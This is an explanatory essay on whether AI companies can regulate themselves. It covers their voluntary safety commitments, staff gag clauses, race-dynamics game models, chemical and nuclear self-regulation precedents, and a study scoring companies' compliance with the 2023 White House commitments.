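# Can AI companies be relied on to regulate themselves? The record of their safety commitments and their limits on staff who speak out

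## What self-regulation means, and why it matters whether insiders can speak

Self-regulation means that a company or industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules without being legally required to. Most of the safety promises made by artificial intelligence (AI) companies take this form. The companies have told governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, hold back a model that looks too risky and, in a few cases, stop training. The most important promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

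An outsider cannot easily check whether a company has kept such a promise, because the test results, the arguments about them and the decision to release are all inside the company. Employees have seen them, but have signed contracts that may limit what they can disclose. Judging how far AI companies can regulate themselves therefore also means asking what their staff may say.

### Between freedom and control

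*Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) discusses the options between leaving businesses alone and threatening them with sanctions, which it describes as the only two choices in the conventional view of regulation. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, distinguishes four arrangements in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008). With no regulation, the market already delivers what the public needs. With self-regulation, an industry runs a scheme without formal oversight or legal backing for its rules. With co-regulation, industry and public authorities run the scheme together, and the authority usually keeps a "backstop" power to step in. With statutory regulation, the state sets the rules and public bodies enforce them.

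American administrative law has a practice similar to co-regulation, called audited self-regulation. *The Use of Audited Self-Regulation as a Regulatory Technique* (1994), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies, defines it as Congress or an agency delegating to a private body the power to enforce laws or agency rules on its members. The agency keeps its own powers of review and action. Unlike a company's promise on its website, the rules are law, and an official can overrule the private body. Even so, the programmes that agencies abandoned or never started had each lacked at least one of the prerequisites and safeguards that ACUS identified. The legal scholar Douglas C. Michael, who studied programmes in which federal agencies leave many compliance decisions to the firms, thought them feasible only if firms had an economic incentive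 to offset the added cost and reported on their own compliance, while the agency watched closely and could still resort to ordinary enforcement.

AI companies mostly work without any of that. They also depart from Ofcom's definition, which describes an industry acting collectively, because they have mostly written their rules individually and each judges its own compliance. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) draws a related distinction between review and accountability. Review means a developer lets government experts look at a model before release, as a 2026 White House executive order invites developers to do. Accountability requires standards and an independent party who can say whether the developer met them. BBB National Programs runs independent schemes of this kind for industry, so it has an interest in recommending them, but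 the distinction is a good one.

Purely private schemes are rarer than the term "self-regulation" suggests. Ofcom found that most self-regulatory schemes arose at least partly because an industry expected that, if it did not act, the state would legislate.

### Promises, documents and contracts

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The White House announced a well-known set of these commitments from seven American companies in July 2023.

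A safety framework is a more detailed published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company chooses its own thresholds for acting and can revise them. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can check whether the card matches what the company had promised in its framework, but they cannot see tests that the company left out of the card.

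Outside evaluators, such as METR or Redwood Research, can sometimes see more. They are independent organisations that a developer allows to examine its models or practices. They may read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, to check what the model is doing.

Staff may be bound by two contract terms that are easy to confuse. A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to reveal the company's non-public information, but does not by itself forbid criticism. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even with true or public information. For example, an engineer might leave a company that, according to newspapers, released a model before finishing its tests. A confidentiality agreement would stop her from publishing the test results, but she could still call the release reckless and cite the newspaper reports. A non-disparagement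 clause would forbid that criticism.

Companies have ordinary reasons to require confidentiality, since they hold trade secrets and their customers' data, and a stolen model could itself be dangerous. It is harder to find a safety reason for banning criticism. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement for departing staff, as saying that it contained both restrictions, that the ban on criticism lasted for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it.

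The law overrides some contracts. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law shields the employee from retaliation. How much this helps depends on what the law treats as wrongdoing. If no statute requires a safety test, an employee who reports that the company skipped one may not be reporting anything unlawful.

### The case for letting companies regulate themselves

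The people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and a regulator would need to learn what they know. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, point out that a regulator who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, and that badly designed rules can increase danger to the public. They add that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. Companies can also change their own rules quickly, which is a considerable advantage in a field where new models appear every few months. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC 2011) lists flexibility, lower cost and the use of industry knowledge among the advantages that advocates claim for self-regulation.

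Reputation gives companies some reason to follow the rules. A company that sells to hospitals and banks for years has reason to avoid a scandal, and one that fears burdensome legislation has reason to behave well before legislators act. Self-regulation has worked elsewhere under such conditions. Ofcom's examples include the Internet Watch Foundation, which gets abusive images of children removed from the internet, and a code under which British mobile operators restricted young people's access to adult content, which Ofcom reviewed in 2008 and found effective.

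Another argument for self-regulation is that for years the alternative was no regulation. Quartz reported in 2024 that the United States had no federal regulation of AI, and BBB National Programs read the 2026 executive order as not creating a comprehensive regime. A company, by contrast, can adopt a testing policy this month. Not everyone who wants restraint wants a government to impose it, since critics fear that government rules would mainly protect the incumbents who help write them. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* observes that if private rules solve the problem, it is hard to see why anyone should mind that they are private, though many people do.

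### The case against it

One objection to self-regulation is that the company decides whether it has broken its own rules. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), writing as Mozilla's head of public policy, said that the White House commitments had neither enforceable penalties nor a watchdog, and so amounted to a handshake agreement. William Saunders (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer believed AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves.

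The other objection would hold even if every company judged itself honestly. A company that holds back loses revenue to its rivals. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) gave the same subcommittee an example from his years at Facebook. In 2018 the company cut back viral videos in favour of posts from friends and family. TikTok took up the viral videos, and Facebook was still trying to win back the audience six years later. One case from social media proves little about AI, and users' tastes surely had something to do with it. But Harris also appended a more relevant example, a New York Times account of Google in December 2022. Google had held back its own chatbot technology out of caution. Within days of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, Google's chief executive had decided to prepare a set of AI products for release, and its top lawyer was telling staff about a "green lane"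 for faster approvals. Some staff objected, and the company settled on a limited release that it would call an experiment.

Harris also argues that AI companies "don't even trust themselves", since most of their chief executives have asked for regulation. The quotations he collects are weaker evidence than he suggests. The head of IBM wanted regulation with a "light touch", and several others supported regulation without endorsing any particular rule. A chief executive might also trust his own company but ask for a law because he distrusts his competitors.

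Regulators' own criteria suggest that self-regulation is a poor fit for AI companies. Ofcom considers it unlikely to work where individual companies have an incentive to stay out of a scheme or to break its code. The Australian government's handbook, as ALRC summarises it, reserves self-regulation for low-risk problems without major public health and safety concerns, and recommends direct government regulation for high-risk ones. Frontier developers describe the risks of their technology as very high.

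### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why rivalry is a serious obstacle. Two companies each choose to be careful or to rush. In each cell, the first number is Company A's payoff and the second is Company B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from being careful and 4 from rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 from being careful and 1 from rushing. A therefore does better by 1 if it rushes, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is wicked and both know about the better outcome.

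If rushing carries a penalty *p*, a company that rushes gets 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 1 − *p* against one that also rushes. Care is better in the first case if 4 − *p* < 3 and in the second if 1 − *p* < 0, so in both cases *p* must exceed 1. With a penalty of 2, rushing brings 2 instead of 3 against a careful rival and −1 instead of 0 against one that rushes, so both companies choose care and neither incurs the penalty. But a company will multiply the penalty by the chance of incurring it. If outsiders would discover the rushing only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10.

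Several real forces could act as *p*. The most obvious is law, including existing law, since the US Federal Trade Commission already acts against deceptive claims about AI. Courts can award damages, though Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the greatest harms. Insurers could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, but the same limit applies. Customers could go elsewhere, but mostly they cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Staff can refuse the work, leave for a competitor or tell people what they have seen. Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and the market have raised the minimum level of safety in the drug industry, and that this explains why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race each other to the bottom.

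The kind of penalty matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores safety precautions faces some probability of exposure, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. We can add this to the table by letting *q* be the probability of exposure and keeping the careful company's payoffs unchanged. Rushing against a careful rival is then worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than the 3 earned by being careful once *q* passes one quarter. Rushing against a rival that also rushes is worth 1 − *q*, which is more than the 0 earned by being careful unless exposure is certain. So the loss of customers can keep two careful companies careful, but it cannot get them out of a race that has already begun. A fine could, because it can leave a company with a loss.

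Another approach is to change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, and four correspond to the numbers in the table: a large shared gain from mutual care (the 3), a small loss for a company that is careful alone (the 0), a small advantage for one that rushes alone (the 4) and a large shared loss when everybody rushes (the 1). The fifth is trust, which doesn't help under the current payoffs because a company certain that its rival would be careful would still rush. Trust begins to matter once the payoff for rushing alone falls below the payoff for mutual care.

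The game counts only what the companies get, though most of the people a disaster would hurt are not players. It also assumes that being first is an advantage and that companies want only profit. Askell and colleagues treat the first assumption as an open question, because companies that enter a market late often do better. They find the second implausible and warn that it can become self-fulfilling.

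It may also have the payoffs wrong. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player gets 2.4 in a round for being unsafe alone, 2 when both players are unsafe, 1 when both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Two unsafe players therefore do better in each round than two safe ones, and there is no dilemma until the risk that builds up over the whole race is counted. Two players who are always safe expect a total of 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, which is less than 59 only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. A company that privately believes the risk is lower than that has no reason to want a rule, even one that also binds its rival.

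Above all, the companies in the table choose once, whereas real ones watch each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out what difference this makes. Two firms choose at every moment a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Write α for how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β for how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and λ for the effective risk of disaster in a race. An equilibrium is a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone. When firms respond only to the current state of the race, the results are these:

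- if λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint restraint is not;
- if λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are possible;
- if λ > (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In one of their examples λ is 0.9, which lies between the limits, so either outcome could occur. If the leading firm in that example slows down until its rival has caught up, and the rival races throughout, the leader ends with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. It would have ended with 0.3448 if it had raced. Slowing down alone is therefore a mistake, though the difference is under 2%.

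Profit-seeking firms can therefore restrain themselves without any government, a possibility the one-shot table leaves out. The shared danger must be large enough to frighten both firms, and unless it is very large, each must also be able to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only on deployment. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then holds only if the delay between development and deployment is short, because a firm with enough time can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. They suggest that a firm might let an evaluator such as METR follow its internal work. In their model, every firm knows the true risk, whereas real companies disagree widely about it.

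### What silence tells outsiders

If detection matters this much, so does what an outsider can learn when nobody inside a company complains. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a frontier developer has a serious hidden problem. If its staff are free to speak, there is a 70% chance that someone speaks out when there is a problem, and a 10% chance when there is none, since people are sometimes mistaken or aggrieved.

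Of a thousand such companies, 200 would have a problem, and nobody would speak at 60 of them. The other 800 would have no problem, and nobody would speak at 720 of them. So 780 companies would be silent, and 60 of those, or about 8%, would have a problem. An outsider who hears nothing can therefore lower her estimate from 20% to about 8%, and she is right to feel reassured.

Now suppose the companies gag their staff, so that someone speaks out with probability 0.1 when there is a problem and 0.05 when there is none. Nobody speaks out at 180 of the 200 companies with a problem, or at 760 of the other 800. Of the 940 silent companies, 180 have a problem. That is about 19%, close to the 20% among all the companies, so outsiders can now learn almost nothing from the same silence.

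An outsider who does not know about the gag is in the worst position. She hears nothing, assumes that people would have spoken, and settles on 8% when the evidence justifies 19%. An agreement that its signatories may not mention therefore does more damage than one that everybody knows about. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* claims that OpenAI kept hundreds of former employees from criticising it and kept most other people, including many current staff, from realising this. The "canaries" of the title come from companies that feared secret government warrants and stated on their websites that they had never received one. They could delete the statement if that changed. Former employees who publicly confirm that they are free to criticise do something similar, because outsiders can then learn something from their later silence.

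Companies can fairly reply that letting staff speak freely also does harm. Among the thousand companies whose staff are free to speak, people raise the alarm at 220, and 80 of those suffer for it despite having no serious problem. An outsider who hears a warning should therefore put the chance of a serious problem at about 64%. False alarms are a reason to have somebody competent investigate what staff report, but a poor reason to prevent warnings.

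Suppose that, in the game, staff are the only people who could expose a company that rushes. If they speak with probability 0.7, a penalty of about 1.4 is enough to make care the better choice. If they speak with probability 0.1, the penalty has to be 10. A gag on staff can therefore remove most of the deterrent effect of a law or liability rule, even if the rule itself doesn't change. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter signed by current and former employees of AI companies, says that without effective government oversight of the companies, these employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

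### Three questions for every promise

Three questions apply equally to the chemical industry's safety code, Anthropic's pledge to pause and OpenAI's contracts with its staff: did the company keep its promise, who could check, and what did the company lose if it broke it? The answers depend on one another. If nobody outside could check, "kept" may mean only that no one has reported a breach, and the value of that evidence depends on whether anyone was free to report one. Judging what a company lost by breaking a promise means comparing what customers, courts, regulators and staff did afterwards with what the company gained. Where a company did hold back, it matters how much it gave up, because a promise that requires no sacrifice has not yet been tested.

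## Two older industries that regulated themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical and nuclear industries each took up self-regulation after a disaster at one company turned the public against the whole industry. Researchers have studied the chemical industry's programme closely and found no sign that its members cut pollution faster than other companies. The nuclear industry's programme is the usually cited example of successful self-regulation.

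### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Soon afterwards there was a leak at another of the company's plants, in West Virginia. Industry polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Well-run companies were suffering for Union Carbide's failures and expected stricter regulation. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its members ratified the programme in 1989, and companies had to adopt it to stay in the association.

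Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 practices. The codes required certain practices but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. The association could expel a member but never did, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

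### Members against non-members

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law had required American factories, including those outside it, to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies until 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members in any year, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

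Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace.

King and Lenox are cautious about this finding. When they controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their 1990 emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members. It is safer to conclude that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

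Their explanation is that a poor performer had the most to gain from joining. Membership made it look like other companies, and it could point to the programme if something went wrong. As long as outsiders could not tell which members were making an effort, a company that made none got the same protection.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They looked at a company's other plants for pressures that made it more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow has more reason to join the programme, but the pressure does nothing directly to its plant in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership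 raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out between three and four years of cuts. The exact figure deserves some caution because, in an earlier draft with fewer plants, they found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7–9% in a few.

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership of Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme and are evidence against calling it a plain failure. One plausible reason for the different result is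 that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly affects the neighbours. Companies will readily copy a rival's good practice if it saves them money, and a programme without penalties can help them do that.

### Adding outside inspectors

According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to King and Lenox that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the industry required every member to have independent auditors certify its management system. The first audits were due by the end of 2007, with renewal every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credits his research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

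Later studies found little evidence that third-party certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after certification became mandatory and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

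Inspection may still be useful. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, and a company with high emissions could have an excellent system. Certification may also have come too late to make a difference. In a draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, which left a voluntary scheme much less to add.

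### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell to 46%, from 69% in 1977. By December the companies that operated American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. The title of *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) refers to the risk that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. The book draws on well over a hundred interviews and describes an industry that had appalling safety practices before the accident and that INPO then helped to transform.

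INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant in stages. It first sends a team to watch the staff at work and tell the managers what is wrong. The team includes engineers who run reactors at other companies and are hard to fool. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a closed meeting, where the head of a poor performer has to face colleagues whose business he is endangering.

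Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer helps set its premiums using INPO's inspections (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Each company also has a direct financial interest in the safety of the others' plants, because the US Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor operators to contribute to the bill after a major accident at any plant, as Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI.

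If none of this works, INPO can take its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox, writing in 2000, counted two times that INPO had done this. The NRC then inspected for itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known case of enforcement is the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a local watchdog group, records that INPO inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after receiving reports that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management had to change, and the company's two most senior executives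 left. Trout credits INPO with their departure, with help from the regulator.

INPO did eventually show at Peach Bottom that it could enforce its standards, and people cite the case as proof. But more than two years passed between INPO's evaluation and the shutdown, and in that time inspections and disapproval from colleagues did not fix the plant. A government agency finally ordered the plant to shut down because somebody had told the agency what was going on in the control room.

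The public could not have followed any of this, because INPO keeps its reports confidential. It gave some of them to the NRC on condition that the agency did not release them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain them, but a federal appeals court sided with the NRC in 1992. INPO argues that operators admit mistakes more freely when their admissions will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. That is probably true, and the quality of the inspections may depend on it. But confidentiality also means that people living near a reactor have to trust INPO and the NRC to act on what they know.

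The NRC did not always deserve that trust. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Project On Government Oversight, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants. The agency had officially "resolved" some of these improvements as early as 1978.

### What made the difference

The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees had interviews and a convincing story, but he could not compare members with non-members because everybody joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a general difficulty with programmes in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement that people credit to INPO might have happened anyway.

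Still, the two programmes differ in ways that fit their results. A shared reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because the chemical companies had one too. King and Lenox note that a trade association worried about reputation can work on public opinion instead of pollution. Nuclear operators were less able to do that because another meltdown would have been impossible to explain away. They would also all have had to help pay for it. There were far fewer nuclear operators, and government regulation shielded most of them from competition, so they could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival.

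Inspection also mattered, as long as inspectors looked at how people ran the plant rather than whether a management system existed. A bad result had consequences. King and Lenox, following Rees, give much of the credit to the NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". In terms of the game between two companies, INPO raised the chance of detecting a careless operator, and the NRC and the insurer supplied most of the penalty.

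These conditions can weaken. Membership of INPO is voluntary, and only one of nine new reactor companies has joined, according to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*, which relays a 2026 investigation by E&E News. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told E&E News that such companies will question anything that does not add to their profits. He also said that the NRC relies on INPO to oversee training programmes, so a company that stays out avoids that oversight as well as peer pressure.

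### Could AI companies copy the nuclear industry?

David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, thinks they should try. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he distinguishes learning about new risks from punishing companies that break rules, two jobs that people confuse when they call for regulation. INPO does the first, and he attributes much of its success to keeping the two separate. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO was better at learning about risks because somebody else was punishing companies that broke the rules.

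AI meets some of the conditions. A few companies dominate frontier AI, and a catastrophe at one of them would probably damage the rest. Academic work on the subject is fairly hopeful. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can use the companies' own expertise, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the literature on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic".

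The other conditions are harder to meet. Victor acknowledges that AI companies compete fiercely. He also expects them to be reluctant to lend their best engineers to a body that inspects rivals, though he thinks enough worried engineers would work for it directly. His most serious reservation is that the American government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly. If King and Lenox are right about the need for a credible threat of government intervention, an AI version of INPO without one would look more like Responsible Care. The industry already has a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but according to Lawfare it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

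Insurance could supply part of the missing penalty. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours a single insurer that would cover only catastrophic risks and would ideally be owned by the major developers it insures. He doubts that such an insurer will appear unless the government requires developers to buy the cover.

Some critics worry more that such a body would serve its founders than that it would be weak. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that the three companies are considering a body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, and that Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, has accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel". In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, a professor of strategy at the University of Bath, recommends the nuclear model but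 takes this danger seriously, as well as the risk that it becomes a public-relations exercise. He thinks private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority.

Bhardwaj also points out that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and a reactor is harder to hide than a model. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was disappointing only because the law required members and non-members to report their emissions in the same way every year. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable data for AI, and each developer chooses most of the tests in its system cards, so a programme as ineffective as Responsible Care could run for years before outsiders could prove it.

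## Commitments to governments: Washington 2023, Seoul 2024, Washington 2026

Governments have several times persuaded a group of AI developers to sign the same promises, most importantly in Washington in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Washington again in 2026. This lets outsiders ask the same questions of each company, though it doesn't give them the uniform data that King and Lenox had.

### The White House commitments of 2023

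Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as a "bridge to government action", with an executive order and legislation to follow. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

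In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies undertake to:

1. red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack or misuse them in order to find dangers;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, with which a thief could run a copy);
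4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by offering rewards;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

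Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the agreement, and anyone can check whether a report exists. They commit only to "work toward" sharing information.

The scope is narrower than the list suggests. The July commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best in the industry, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. They therefore did not require a company that lagged behind its rivals to test or report on its best model. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signatory's own best model. This brought in the best new models from lagging companies, but still excluded any new model weaker than the company's strongest, however many people might use it.

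The companies also "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments. By their own wording, they therefore still apply, unless the newer state laws count as such regulations.

### What the companies could show

The fullest check so far is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the original text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 were enough to show it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored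 each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

The two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480, about one in four. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous, because two people giving yes-or-no scores at random at the average rate would have agreed about half the time. The team blames much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments. A company can hardly be sure it has met a promise if careful readers can't agree on whether it has.

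The average company earned 53.3% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain this, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suggest that the early signatories already worked in ways closer to the commitments. Inflection scored only 36.7% despite signing in July. The other six July signatories were also the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Because the same six large developers raise the average in both comparisons, the effect of signing early or joining the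 forum cannot be separated from the effect of being that kind of company.

The averages for each commitment vary even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
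| Security of model weights | 23% |

The figure at the top is misleading. Fourteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated content, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce sound or images. Several of the others earned the points because they had nothing to mark. A company that made only text models could have ignored every commitment and still scored four points this way, as many as Apple earned in total.

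Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points available, and most companies earned none. The paper's average for this commitment is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The gap equals three points in the companies' combined score and seems to come from Palantir, which is among eleven companies with zero in the text but has all three points in the table of scores. The commitment ranks last with either average, partly because some signatories, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, mostly do not develop models and had few weights to protect.

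The score for red-teaming is more troubling because testing models for danger was the first thing the White House asked for. Only seven companies had published adequate evidence of internal red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered every risk area on the White House's list.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, though the company may still have done the work. Apart from the commitment on reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. A developer might run an excellent programme for catching spies among its staff and have good reason not to describe it. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so others could probably disclose more.

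The method can also overstate a company's compliance. Companies decide what to publish, and one may earn a point for a well-written policy that its engineers ignore. The 53.3% therefore measures how much the companies chose to demonstrate and is a poor estimate of how often they kept their word.

Public reporting is the exception, because here the companies specifically promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had reported safety evaluations of their flagship models. For the other eleven, the lack of a report is close to proof that they broke the promise, though some may not have released a model powerful enough for it to cover. Two of the five points OpenAI lost were for failing to report its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

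An earlier inquiry reached similar conclusions. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting.

Some companies have also published their own accounts, which the researchers did not always accept. Meta counted the documents it releases with its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information beyond what a company makes public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find bugs but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better with a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken. The page doesn't prove that the steps were sufficient, but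 critics can use it to find what to check.

None of this shows whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 had reported their models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants customers will do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they have done, especially what they would not have done without the commitments.

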